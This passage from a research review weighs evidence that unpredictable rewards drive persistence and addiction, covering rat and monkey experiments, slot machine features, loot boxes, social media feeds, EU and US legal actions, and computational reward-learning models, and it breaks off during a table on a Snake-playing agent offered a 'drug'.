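Most of these explanations predict, as the inference account does, that animals with experience of long losing streaks will persist longer. The predictions differ most after very long streaks. After 200 unrewarded presses on a random ratio of 20, an animal that reasons well should expect little further reward, but one that has learned to respond to frustration might keep pressing.

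There is less direct evidence on how unpredictability affects extinction than is commonly thought. Doyle and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Robinson and colleagues gave rats access to a non-drug reward, either in regular periods or unpredictably. The rats with unpredictable access responded more after the rewards stopped and were readier to start again when a cue for the reward returned. But the researchers varied the access periods, the number of responses, the size of the reward and the chance of getting it all at once, so the result doesn't show which of these mattered. Doyle and colleagues found no study of whether unpredictable access to drugs slows extinction or makes relapse more likely.

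### When cues become more attractive

In a common experiment on cues, a lever slides into a rat's cage for a few seconds, and food then drops into a dish whatever the rat does. Some rats approach and gnaw the lever (sign-tracking), while others go to the dish (goal-tracking). In *When cues take the wheel*, Bode, Krasniqi and colleagues (2026) warn that rats fall along a continuum between the two rather than into separate types, and that each laboratory chooses its own cut-off points.

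When food follows the lever at random only half the time, rats typically approach the lever more vigorously and persistently than when food always follows. Heck and colleagues report this effect in several species. Irregular timing can also produce it. In one of the rat experiments, the effect was clearest when both the chance and the amount of food varied. Approach also increased in rats that had first learned with a reliable cue.

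The effect of unpredictable rewards can persist after the unpredictability ends. Rats that began training with highly uncertain rewards continued to respond more strongly to cues, regardless of more recent conditions. Pigeons trained with uncertain rewards pecked a cue far more than pigeons trained with predictable ones, and kept doing so when a new stimulus replaced the cue.

Heck and colleagues find this puzzling, because an unreliable cue should be worth less to the animal, and animals offered a choice usually avoid uncertainty. They suggest that an unreliable cue may act as a challenge, triggering stress responses that mobilise effort, or may prompt the animal to explore. Dopamine signals that learning cannot eliminate may also contribute. Whichever explanation is right, an animal's vigorous approach to a cue does not show that it would choose the reward schedule the cue signals.

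Unpredictable rewards also don't make every cue more attractive. In *Chronic exposure to a gambling-like schedule of reward predictive stimuli*, Zack, Featherstone and colleagues (2014) exposed groups of eight rats to a light that was followed by sugar solution 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. The light was directly above the place where the sugar arrived. In two of their three experiments, the rats' visits to that place broadly followed the reward rate, so the 50% group made fewer visits than the 100% group. This fits Heck and colleagues' observation that goal-tracking weakens under uncertainty when the cue is a light or a tone.

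### Sensitisation to amphetamine

Rats given repeated doses of amphetamine become progressively more active in response to the drug. This change, called sensitisation, is a sign that their dopamine system has become more reactive, and some researchers think it contributes to addiction. If unpredictable reward has a similar effect on the brain, rats exposed to it should also react more strongly to amphetamine.

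Zack and colleagues describe an earlier test by Singer and colleagues, in which male rats pressed a lever for saccharin in 55 daily one-hour sessions. One group was rewarded after every 20 presses (a fixed ratio), and the other after a varying number of presses that averaged 20 (a variable ratio). After a low dose of amphetamine, the variable-ratio rats were 50% more active than the fixed-ratio rats. The two groups were equally active after an injection of salt water. This is good evidence that unpredictability matters, since the rats were assigned to the schedules at random and both schedules required the same average number of presses per reward.

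Zack and colleagues then asked whether rats had to earn the reward for this to happen. Their rats received the light and the sugar in 15 sessions without pressing anything, and then got several doses of amphetamine. Another group got sugar with no light before it. The researchers predicted that rats whose light was followed by sugar half the time would react most strongly to the drug, because that light was the least useful for predicting what would happen.

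The results were mixed. In the first experiment, the 50% group was significantly more active than both the 100% group and the group without a light. In the second, it was more active than these groups after a final small dose, but not after the larger doses, to which the 25% group came to react most. The third experiment used Lewis rats, a strain that sensitises easily. The 50% group was the most active after the last large dose, and was again more active than the two comparison groups after the final small dose.

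Most of the overall tests for a difference between groups were not significant, so the case depends on comparisons the researchers planned in advance. They also point out that the 50% group ranked first in four of five comparisons of later doses, but these comparisons are not independent, because in two of the experiments the same rats were used for two comparisons. The effect was also much smaller than Singer and colleagues found, perhaps because the training was shorter or the rats did not have to work for the sugar.

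Doyle and colleagues describe work by Mascia and colleagues in which rats first earned saccharin on either a variable-ratio or a fixed-ratio schedule. The variable-ratio rats later took more amphetamine when each successive dose required more work. Unpredictable rewards can thus make a different reward more attractive later, even when the first is only a sweet taste. Neither greater activity nor harder work for a drug shows that the behaviour would continue despite harm.

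### Persistence despite electric shocks

Jones and colleagues tested persistence despite harm directly. Their analysis covered 120 rats that worked for cocaine and 55 that worked for food, and each trial went like this:

1. The rat pressed a "seeking" lever until it met the requirement, which was either a random ratio of 20 or a random interval averaging 60 seconds.
2. The seeking lever withdrew and a "taking" lever appeared.
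3. One press on the taking lever delivered an injection of cocaine or a food pellet.

After about a month of training, the researchers added a brief foot shock at the end of step 1 on a random third of trials, for four days. The rat could still collect its reward after a shock. They called a rat resistant if it kept earning rewards at close to its earlier rate. The table compares the two schedules by this measure. The standard deviations are rough effect sizes calculated from the published test statistics.

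| Reward and sex | Rats | Over all four days | On the fourth day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine, male | 72 | More resistance on the interval schedule | More on the interval schedule, by about 0.8 standard deviations |
| Cocaine, female | 48 | More resistance on the interval schedule | No clear difference |
| Food, male | 33 | No clear difference | No clear difference; most rats resistant on both |
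| Food, female | 22 | No clear difference | More on the interval schedule, by about 1 standard deviation |

The interval schedule raised resistance to shock in both sexes when the reward was cocaine, and in females when it was food, but the evidence is firm only for males on cocaine. Those males took more cocaine and more shocks than males on the ratio schedule, even though they had taken less cocaine before the shocks began. Females on the two schedules completed similar numbers of trials under shock, and those on the interval schedule looked more resistant because they had completed fewer before the shocks began.

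This counts against the popular claim that variable ratios are the schedule most likely to produce compulsion. Most rats trained on the random ratio, the schedule that resembles a slot machine, cut back on cocaine when it came with shocks. Jones and colleagues cite a similar result from Seiler and colleagues, in which mice working for sugar took more shocks on a random interval of 60 seconds than on a random ratio of 20.

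Neither schedule in the rat experiment was predictable, so the result can't show whether unpredictability itself makes animals more resistant to punishment. Unpredictability is evidently not necessary for resistance, since other laboratories have found rats that keep taking cocaine on a fixed ratio of 5 despite shocks. Those rats, however, had taken cocaine for longer before the shocks.

The meaning of resistance on an interval schedule is also in some doubt. A rat that presses 20 times a minute takes about three seconds to collect a reward once it is ready, so it can earn one about every 63 seconds. If it presses half as often, it still earns one every 66 seconds, a loss of less than 5%. On a random ratio schedule, pressing half as often halves the rewards. In the cocaine experiment, shocks reduced pressing by a similar proportion on both schedules. The interval rats may have been just as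 discouraged as the others, but their remaining presses still produced most of the rewards and shocks.

Jones and colleagues reply that this is not the whole explanation, because how fast rats pressed before the shocks did not correlate with how much of their rewards they kept. They suspect that the interval schedule encourages habits, meaning actions that continue even when their outcome has lost its value. The delay between most presses and their result may also make it harder for a rat to learn that pressing leads to shocks. Their earlier study supports the habit explanation only in part. Rats that resisted shocks tended to act out of habit afterwards, but habitual pressing beforehand did not predict which rats would resist.

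The male rats working for food show that resistance to shocks need not be compulsive. On both schedules, the males that earned food fastest before the shocks began were the most resistant. As a group, the males gained about 100 grams during the study, compared with 20 for the females. For a large, hungry rat, a pellet may be worth an occasional shock lasting a third of a second. Calling this behaviour compulsive would require evidence that the rat loses more than it gains.

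### What happens when the alternative is cheap

Capture also means passing up better options, which Doyle and colleagues' laboratory has tested by letting monkeys choose between cocaine and food. When each required 100 or 200 responses, switching cocaine from a fixed-ratio to a variable-ratio schedule made the monkeys choose it more often. The same change to the food schedule made them choose food more often, but only at 200 responses. So an unpredictable schedule can shift choice towards a healthy option as well as a harmful one.

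In a later experiment, the laboratory required an average of 100 responses for cocaine and varied the number required for food. The variable schedule increased cocaine choice when food required 50 or 100 responses, but had no effect when food required 25. With the opioid fentanyl, the effect was much smaller but occurred at every food requirement. For both drugs, the schedule mattered mainly at intermediate doses.

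These limits suggest that the monkeys were weighing effort against reward, since the variable schedule lost its advantage when the alternative took little enough work or the dose was large enough. Doyle and colleagues worry about people for whom neither condition holds. Someone living in poverty may have to work hard for small, unreliable amounts of a drug and have few affordable alternatives, and Doyle and colleagues argue that this could worsen addiction. That is plausible, but most of the direct evidence comes from a few monkeys and from people making hypothetical choices about heroin.

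In one of the few studies with a real drug in people, smokers who were told they could not smoke during a session, and then unexpectedly got the chance, lit up sooner than smokers who had known in advance that they could smoke, but they did not smoke more.

Some clinics use unpredictable rewards to help people stop taking drugs. Patients who pass a drug test can win prizes of varying size, but may win nothing. Doyle and colleagues report that this works as well as giving vouchers of fixed value, even though the average payout is lower.

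## How gambling machines, loot boxes and feeds sustain use

A slot machine pays on a random ratio, like the levers in some of the animal experiments, but its designers also choose how fast it plays, how it presents losses, and what players see and hear. Researchers have tested these features one at a time. Many experiments measured excitement, brain activity or stated preferences, which cannot show that a feature kept anyone playing. Counting the bets people make after a machine stops paying, or measuring the time and money they spend in a real venue, gives stronger evidence.

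### Random payoffs and the pause between bets

James, O'Malley and Tunney (2016), in *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others*, measured persistence directly. They randomly assigned 122 people from a university to simulated slot machines that paid on either 30% or 70% of spins, with a pause of 3 or 10 seconds between spins. On every spin, participants could bet 3 pence or skip, and a win paid 20 pence on average. Once a participant had won £10, the machine gave no warning and paid nothing for the last 50 spins. The table gives the average number of bets during those 50 spins, calculated from the published regression.

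| Chance of winning before payouts stopped | 3-second pause | 10-second pause |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19 | 26 |
| 70% | 8 | 6 |

People used to rare wins persisted much longer, but they also had more reason to. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation for animals, that a player starts with a 1% suspicion that the payouts have ended. An ideal reasoner would need about 4 losses in a row on the 70% machine to think this more likely than not, and about 13 on the 30% machine. Participants made roughly one and a half to two times that many bets on both machines. Much of the difference in persistence could therefore come from how long it takes to notice that the payouts have ended. Participants on the 30% machine also needed more than three times as many bets to win £10, so they had more practice at betting.

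The longer pause seemed to increase persistence on the 30% machine, but this result is less certain because James and colleagues excluded three people from that group who quit almost as soon as the payouts ended. They were excluded for treating £10 as a natural stopping point. Including them would lower the group's average from 26 to about 23.

Both machines were random, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of unpredictability. Both were also profitable for the player until the payouts stopped, whereas a traditional three-reel machine pays on about 9% of spins and loses the player money on average. Being slow to notice that payouts have stopped can explain why someone keeps betting on a machine that no longer pays, but not why they keep betting on one that is working as designed.

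### Faster play

Harris and Griffiths (2017) reviewed eleven studies in *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* and reported that players generally prefer faster games and find them more exciting. The effects on behaviour were less consistent. The table shows four of the experiments.

| Players and setting | Seconds per game | What changed at the faster speed |
|---|---|---|
| 43 people without gambling problems, laboratory | 5 or 15 | More games, but no clear difference in time or money spent |
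| 24 gamblers, laboratory | 3.5 or 5 | More games, but no clear difference in money spent |
| 10 people in treatment for gambling, laboratory | 2 or 10 | 56 games instead of 39 |
| 779 gamblers, real venues | 3.5 or 5 | No clear difference in time, bets or losses |

People almost automatically play more games when each game is faster, because ten minutes fits 120 five-second games but only 40 fifteen-second ones. The people in treatment made more bets on the fast game but probably spent less time on it, because 56 two-second games take under two minutes and 39 ten-second games take more than six. The largest and most realistic experiment found no effect, although it compared two fairly similar speeds.

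Speed may matter more for people who already have a gambling problem. In another experiment that Harris and Griffiths review, nine of 15 people with gambling problems kept playing a two-second game until the researchers stopped them, compared with one of 15 people without such problems. Both groups played at the same speed, so the result doesn't show that speed made it harder to stop. In a separate study, people with gambling problems reported more difficulty stopping when the game was fast and the sound was on. This finding relies on self-report, and the published account leaves out how much faster the game was.

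### Near misses

A near miss is a loss that resembles a win, such as two cherries and a lemon on a machine that pays for three cherries. A near miss on a real slot machine gives no information about the next spin. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, found considerable evidence that near misses affect heart rate, skin conductance and activity in brain regions that respond to wins, but much weaker evidence that near misses keep people playing.

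In one of the most cited experiments, groups of players saw near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins. After the researchers removed both the wins and the near misses, the groups made an average of 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7 further bets, respectively. Results varied widely within the 30% group, so a few very persistent players may have raised its average. A later attempt to reproduce the pattern mostly failed. In another well-known experiment, players kept going longer after the wins ended if they still saw near misses. They had good reason to, because earlier in the experiment a near miss had come before every win and had meant a 75% chance of winning on the next spin.

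In a cleaner test by Pisklak and colleagues, students paid 5 cents per play and won 40 cents on a fifth of plays. After 300 plays, the researchers replaced the wins with near misses for some students and, for others, with "far misses", in which only the last two symbols matched the winning pattern. Among the 178 students who reached that point, the number of further plays did not differ clearly between the groups. The data favoured no effect by a factor of about 2.4, which is modest evidence.

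This kind of test may not be sensitive enough to detect a small effect of near misses. In a further experiment, even a signal that reliably came before food did not make pigeons respond more after the food stopped, although their pecking at the signal showed that they had learned the connection. The stronger claim still appears in *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* (2026), which describes near misses on 30% of spins as increasing persistence.

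### Losses presented as wins, and the sounds that go with them

Modern slot machines let players bet on many lines at once. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* gives the example of someone who bets one cent on each of 20 lines and gets 15 cents back. The player has lost 5 cents, but the machine plays sounds and animations much like those for a win. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win. Betting on more lines makes payouts of any size far more common. In a slot simulation that the roulette paper cites, 15.4% of spins paid something with one line in play and 47.9% did with twenty.

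*Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots* (Graydon, Stange and Dixon, 2018) reports an experiment in which 33 students divided 100 spins among four games. Two games paid back 115% of the money bet and two paid back 85%. One game in each pair had 14 disguised losses per 100 spins, and all four had 19 real wins. When asked which game they wanted to keep playing, 58% of the students chose the profitable game with disguised losses and 24% chose the profitable game without them.

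The students also rated the first of these games higher, at 75 points out of 100 compared with 53. Of the two losing games, they rated the one with disguised losses lower, at 30 compared with 41, though this difference narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for significance. Players lose money on average on real slot machines, so the experiment does not clearly show that disguised losses make a typical machine more attractive.

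It also provides little evidence about persistence. After the payouts stopped, students kept playing for an average of 17 spins on the profitable game with disguised losses and 11 on the profitable game without them. The overall difference between the games was not significant, and the students had chosen which game to play.

Graydon and colleagues cite two better tests of persistence. In their own earlier experiment, players on a losing streak continued significantly longer if the streak included a moderate number of disguised losses than if it included only a few. In records from real machines, people were also more likely to continue after a disguised loss than after an ordinary one. The second result is close to experimental evidence because the machine picks outcomes at random, but people who bet on more lines see more disguised losses and may differ in other ways. The evidence that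 disguised losses prolong play is therefore stronger than the evidence that near misses do.

The sound probably helps disguise these losses. Players usually wait slightly longer before the next spin after a win than after a loss. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour to Show That Negative Sounds Can Reveal the True*, gave disguised losses a negative sound, and the pauses after them became more like those after ordinary losses. This shows that players responded differently to each outcome, but not that they stopped sooner. More generally, Bode and colleagues conclude that most experiments on gambling cues, such as lights and sounds, measure feelings and bodily responses and reveal little about how cues change choice or effort.

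### Players who are not playing to win

The features so far all concern wins, real or apparent. In *Addiction by Design* (2012), the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, who spent years interviewing gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas, describes players who wanted instead to stay in "the zone", a state of absorption in which time, money and other people fade from attention. One woman told her that she no longer played to win but to keep playing, and that she put her winnings back into the machine.

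A regular player can't predict the next payout but can count on becoming absorbed in the game, which complicates any explanation based on uncertainty alone. Van Timmeren and Clark (2026), in *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?*, similarly argue that excitement and escape from distress are largely predictable, because they come with the bet whatever its outcome. Gambling machines could then keep people playing much as cigarettes keep people smoking, by reliably producing a feeling.

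Manuali (2025), in *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media*, tries to keep uncertainty in the explanation by separating rewards from moods. On this view, the money is an uncertain reward and the zone is a reliable mood. But Manuali also defines reward as the main thing that motivates behaviour. For the woman who put her winnings back, that seems to be the zone, so by his definition her reward is fairly certain.

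Uncertainty could still help produce the absorption, since a game might not hold anyone's attention for hours if they knew every result in advance. We can't settle this from Schüll's interviews, because experienced players were describing what they want now, which may differ from what first attracted them. The same woman recalled that winning was exciting at first.

Habit might explain some of the change. Van Timmeren and Clark describe 60 novices who sped up over three sessions on a slot machine, as people do when an action becomes automatic. But practice speeds up most tasks, and the two found no study that had tested for habit in people with gambling disorder by devaluing an outcome. They also note that habits form faster on interval schedules than on ratio schedules, as the researchers suspected in the rat experiment with shocks, so a random ratio schedule is a less obvious source of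 habit than people often assume.

### Loot boxes

A loot box is an item in a video game that gives the player a random reward, such as a rare weapon or costume. Some games sell them for real money. *Meta-analysis of the relationship between problem gambling, excessive gaming and loot box spending* (Garea, Drummond and colleagues, 2021) found a correlation of about 0.26 between spending on loot boxes and symptoms of problem gambling, which means each accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other. The association is real, but many heavy spenders may not have gambling problems.

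The correlation between loot box use and problem gambling has at least three possible explanations. Loot boxes could teach people to enjoy gambling. People who already have a gambling problem could be drawn to loot boxes because they resemble gambling. Or something else, such as impulsivity, could increase both loot box use and problem gambling. All three explanations predict a positive correlation, so combining more surveys makes the estimate more precise without showing which explanation is right.

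Surveying the same people more than once can show whether loot box spending comes before gambling. In *The gamblers of the future?*, Brooks and Clark (2022) surveyed young adults twice, six months apart. Among those who did not gamble at first, people who spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have started gambling by the second survey. Spending on items with known contents did not predict this, so a general willingness to spend money in games is not a good explanation. But the researchers did not assign anyone to buy loot boxes, so a taste for chance could have led people first to loot boxes and later to gambling.

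### Feeds

Popular accounts often compare scrolling through a feed to pulling the lever of a slot machine. Manuali's account is more careful. He lists four features, which he calls addictive motivational scaffolds, that probably make an activity more addictive:

- scores or other numbers that measure success;
- uncertainty about whether a reward will come and how large it will be;
- a short wait for the reward;
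- striking colours, movements or sounds.

He doesn't claim that an activity needs all four to be addictive, or that all four guarantee addiction. On social media, the first two apply mainly to posting, because a post gets a visible but unpredictable number of likes. For people who only watch, he points to short videos, which bring each reward sooner, and to brightly coloured buttons. His account of watching leaves out reward uncertainty, which is central to the slot-machine comparison, although the next video is often hard to predict.

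The evidence for the four features is mostly indirect. For example, to isolate the short wait, Manuali uses a game about smashing glass, in a relaxed mode that has no levels and few surprises. He infers that the mode is motivating because such modes are popular, but acknowledges that he knows of no statistics on whether it increased use. Popularity shows that people like these modes, but not that they have trouble stopping.

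*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) provides more direct evidence on social reward. The researchers analysed over a million posts from more than 4,000 people and found that the timing of posts fitted a model in which people learn from the likes they receive. In an experiment, 176 participants posted more quickly when they received more likes on average. This is good evidence that likes act as rewards. But the researchers changed the average number of likes, not how predictable they were, so the experiment does not test whether variable likes keep people posting more than steady ones do.

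The closest experiment to a test of endless content is *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (Schaffner, Ulloa and colleagues, 2025). Among 76 Netflix users, turning off autoplay, which starts the next episode automatically, reduced daily watching and session length without changing how unpredictable the content was. Removing the need to decide whether to keep watching may be enough to prolong use.

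Experts disagree about whether heavy use of feeds should be called an addiction. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual groups gambling disorder with the addictions and lists internet gaming disorder as a condition for further study, but has no diagnosis for social media. Manuali's working definition requires only some of seven signs, including craving, use despite negative consequences, and neglect of activities the person used to care about. Someone absorbed in a demanding new job might show two or three of these signs.

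Another objection is that people return to feeds for the content, such as news from friends, and would do so whatever the design. Manuali replies that the design must matter, because people keep scrolling even though much of what they see is dull or upsetting. But a person might put up with many bad videos to find a good one, so this reply is weaker than it looks. The Netflix experiment better supports his conclusion, because users watched less when one feature changed and the content stayed the same.

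### What regulators and courts have found

The European Commission has brought several cases under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In February 2026, it issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design, including its infinite scroll, could push people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its parent company's worldwide turnover. The company called the findings false and promised to challenge them.

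In July, the Commission told Meta to dismantle similar features, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). A second TikTok case about "rabbit holes" of content that could harm users' mental health followed in November. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, welcomes the case but notes that these findings are also preliminary. The companies can still respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

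In March 2026, a day after a verdict in New Mexico, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The jury awarded $6 million. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies appealed in July (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

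Meta settled other cases before a verdict, so the courts did not decide whether the claims were true. In August, it agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, as PBS News reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). In October, it settled with a teenager during the trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

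These outcomes address different questions from an experiment. A civil jury decides whether a company should pay a particular person, usually by judging what is more likely than not. Its verdict could be correct even if the same features did little to most other users. The Commission judges whether a company has properly assessed and reduced a risk, and a company can fail in that duty before anyone has measured the harm. A verdict adds no new data, though the evidence presented in a case may include the company's own experiments, which would bear on causation.

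### Measures that reduce use

As the experiments on speed showed, slowing a game down usually reduces the number of bets, but it doesn't reliably reduce the time or money people spend. Short pauses have given mixed results. Harris and Griffiths cite experiments in which people with gambling problems persisted no longer than others when they had to wait five seconds between games. The wait may have given them time to think or made the game less enjoyable.

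In *The Relationship Between Gambling Event Frequency, Motor Response Inhibition, Arousal*, players of a slow game took 0.84 seconds on average to press the button when they could bet. With brief pauses in play, they took 0.69 seconds, so the pauses did not make them respond more deliberately. These figures measure reaction times, not how long people chose to play.

Longer breaks can backfire. In a study cited by James and colleagues, forced breaks increased people's motivation to continue gambling when the breaks contained nothing aimed at their attitudes or behaviour. The study measured the urge to gamble rather than further play, but its result is consistent with James and colleagues' own finding that people persisted longer with ten-second pauses. A break that includes information about losses might work better than an empty one.

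Limits on the size of bets have stronger support. Harris and Griffiths report that in the experiment with 779 gamblers in real venues, a maximum bet of $1 reduced both play and losses, whereas slower reels made no clear difference. Losses fell partly because each bet put less money at risk. The reduction in play is more informative, since people could have made up for smaller bets by playing longer.

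*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some received an app that let them set daily limits on other apps. Although the limits were optional, the app reduced their use of social media, web browsers and YouTube by about 16% over twelve weeks. Another group was paid to use these apps less, and their use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that some of their earlier use had been habit. Willingness to restrict one's own future use is closer to evidence of compulsion than screen time is, because it shows that people expect to use the apps more than they want to.

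## Whether capture by noise is a form of addiction

Theories of addiction and designs for curious agents both rely on prediction errors and share some mathematics, so a person who can't stop gambling partly resembles an agent that can't leave a noisy TV. But the two errors measure different things, which affects whether a source attracts the learner more, less or equally as experience grows.

### Two kinds of prediction error

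An ordinary reward learner keeps an estimate V of the reward that an action brings. After each reward r, the reward prediction error, r − V, moves the estimate:

new V = V + η × (r − V)

where η, the learning rate, sets how far each error moves the estimate. *Nonhuman gamblers*, a review of gambling-like behaviour in rodents, primates and robots, explains that a positive error also makes the learner more likely to repeat the action. Dopamine neurons respond to unexpected rewards much as this theory predicts.

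Suppose a lever gives a reward of 1 half the time and nothing otherwise. Once V has reached 0.5, wins and losses push it equally far in opposite directions. With η = 0.1, V keeps fluctuating by about 0.11 but doesn't drift upwards. A lever that always gives 0.5 ends up with the same value, so randomness alone creates no lasting attraction.

A curiosity agent makes two kinds of prediction error. The first is its world model's error about the random pixel. The agent's reward is the square of this error, 0.25, so positive and negative errors can't cancel. The second is the controller's reward prediction error, which it uses to learn the value of looking at the pixel. After training, the controller predicts a reward of 0.25 and receives exactly that, whichever value the pixel shows. Its reward prediction error is therefore zero, even though the world model still can't predict the pixel.

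*Dopamine role in learning and action inference* (Bogacz, 2020) proposes that animals act to reduce prediction errors, nearly the opposite of seeking them. When a lever appears in front of a hungry rat, reward becomes available, but the rat has no plan to get it. This mismatch raises dopamine, which helps the rat form a plan, and dopamine falls once the rat has a suitable one. If this is right, a lasting error signals that the rat's plan isn't good enough, whereas a curiosity agent treats a lasting error as success.

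Random payoffs can attract a reward learner for longer if it learns less from losses than from wins. Suppose a $1 bet has a 30% chance of returning $3, so the player loses 10 cents on average. An unbiased learner comes to value the bet at around −10 cents. A learner that adjusts half as much after losses as after wins comes to value it at around +38 cents and keeps playing. *A neuronal mechanism underlying decision-making deficits during hyperdopaminergic states* reports a similar bias in animals given cocaine or amphetamine, which learned less from losses but no less from wins.

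*Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) describes another route, which the neuroscientist David Redish and colleagues proposed in 2007. In their model, wins raise the value of a situation, while losses lead the learner to decide that it was in a different kind of situation. A gambler who treats losses as exceptions never lowers the value of betting. The simulated gamblers were especially susceptible to near misses and surprising wins. Both routes depend on a bias in how the learner handles rewards, but noise can capture an agent without that bias.

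### A drug signal that learning cannot cancel

Redish published his best-known model in 2004. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, assumes that dopamine carries the reward prediction error and that a drug such as cocaine raises dopamine directly. Leaving out delays and later rewards, the error after a dose is the larger of two quantities:

R − V + D, or D

where R is the ordinary reward from the drug and D is the dopamine that the drug adds. For a natural reward, D is zero and the learner follows the usual rule. With a drug, the error can never fall below D, however high V already is.

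Redish used R = 1 and D = 0.025 in his simulations. The table uses the same numbers for a single action with a learning rate of 0.1, starting from V = 0.

| Times taken | Value of a natural reward of 1 | Value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 36 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 3.41 |

The two are almost indistinguishable at first. Once the drug's value has passed 1, each dose raises it by 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0025. After about 440 doses, the learner values the drug more than a natural reward of 2, although the drug still delivers an ordinary reward of 1.

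This result depends on the floor under the error. If the drug instead added 0.025 to the error each time, V would settle at 1.025, and the drug would have the same effect as a slightly larger meal.

Redish's model resembles the noise reward because in both, learning can remove only part of the error. For the curiosity agent watching the pixel, the permanent part is the variance of the signal. That error is the agent's reward, and the agent values it correctly. In Redish's model, the permanent error is in the valuation, so the learner's estimate moves further and further from the reward it receives. A steady reward of 0.3 per step would draw the agent away from the pixel whether it had looked ten times or ten million, but the simulated drug user needs a larger and larger alternative to give up the drug.

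Redish thought it highly unlikely that value rises without limit, since the brain compensates for repeated drug use. He also ran a version of the model in which each dose reduced the effect of all later rewards and drug signals by 1%. The simulations behaved similarly, but the values stayed finite. In the example above, the drug's value would never pass about 1.25.

The model seems to imply that only drugs can cause addiction. *Disordered gambling* raises this objection, noting that cue learning works similarly in gambling, where no drug stimulates dopamine. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* offers a model that needs no drug. While giving in to temptation, its learner forms a simplified picture of how its situation leads to the reward, and then fails to revise that picture. The estimated values can't match the true ones, so a large positive reward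 prediction error remains at the goal after many repetitions.

This is the closest formal parallel to a noisy TV, especially to the lamp whose rule was too complex for the agent's model. In both cases, an error persists because the learner's model is too limited to remove it. The parallel is only partial because one error is about reward and the other is about observations.

### Blocking experiments with cocaine and nicotine

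Redish's model predicts that an effect called blocking should not occur with drugs. In blocking, a tone already predicts food, and a light then appears together with the tone. Animals learn little about the light because the food is no longer a surprise, so there is no error to learn from. If the reward is instead a drug that always produces a positive error, animals should learn about the light as well.

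Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found that the earlier cue did block learning about the new one. This is evidence against the model, but cocaine may not be the best drug for testing it. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, point out that cocaine keeps dopamine in the gaps between neurons for longer but tends to reduce the firing of dopamine neurons. Nicotine increases the short bursts of firing that are thought to carry the error.

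They therefore ran the test with nicotine or food, using 134 male rats:

1. Over ten daily sessions, some rats received the reward together with a light or a tone. For the others, the cue and the reward came at different times.
2. Over four more sessions, all the rats received the reward together with a new cue. For the rats that had already learned a cue, the old and new cues appeared at the same time.
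3. The rats could then press a lever that turned on the new cue, or another lever that did nothing.

With food, rats that had already learned a cue showed blocking, making 59% of their presses on the lever for the new cue, compared with 69% for the other rats. With nicotine, the figures were 57% and 55%, so there was no sign of blocking.

However, the difference between food and nicotine was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Also, neither nicotine group clearly preferred the lever for the new cue. Because even the comparison group showed little learning for the old cue to block, the absence of blocking means little.

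Jaffe and colleagues found stronger support among the seven rats that had worked hardest for the first nicotine cue. These rats made 91% of their presses on the lever for the first cue and 74% for the second. This drop was not statistically significant, but the drop from 92% to 66% among eight similar food rats was. With only seven nicotine rats, the lack of a significant result is not good evidence that there was no real drop. The researchers also chose these rats for their high scores on the first cue, so somewhat lower scores on the second were likely anyway.

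In his 2021 review, Redish writes that the rats that responded most to nicotine showed blocking with food but not with nicotine, exactly as his model predicts. This overstates the result, since each rat received only one of the two rewards. He is more convincing when he argues that most animals that take drugs don't lose control of their use, so an average over all of them could hide a mechanism that operates in a few.

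The evidence for the model's other predictions is mixed. The model predicts two bursts of dopamine, one at the cue and one at the drug, and researchers have found both, though in different parts of a brain region called the nucleus accumbens. It also predicts that every further dose makes a drug more valuable. Marks and colleagues trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other. According to the model, the remaining lever should still have gained value, but the rats' behaviour did not fit that prediction.

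*A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) revises Redish's model by assuming that long-term use makes the reward system less sensitive. The revised model can account for blocking with cocaine and for drug seeking under punishment. This makes the idea of a lasting drug signal more plausible but weakens the claim that learning can never compensate for it.

### An artificial agent offered a drug

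Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to produce addiction in an agent playing the video game Snake. The player steers a snake around a grid, and the snake grows with each seed it eats, which makes it harder to keep it from hitting itself. Behzadan and colleagues added a second food, which they called a drug. In two of the three conditions, the drug gave a larger reward than a seed and made the snake grow more.

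| Condition | Reward for a seed | Reward for the drug | Growth from the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak drug | 20 | 30 | 4 squares |
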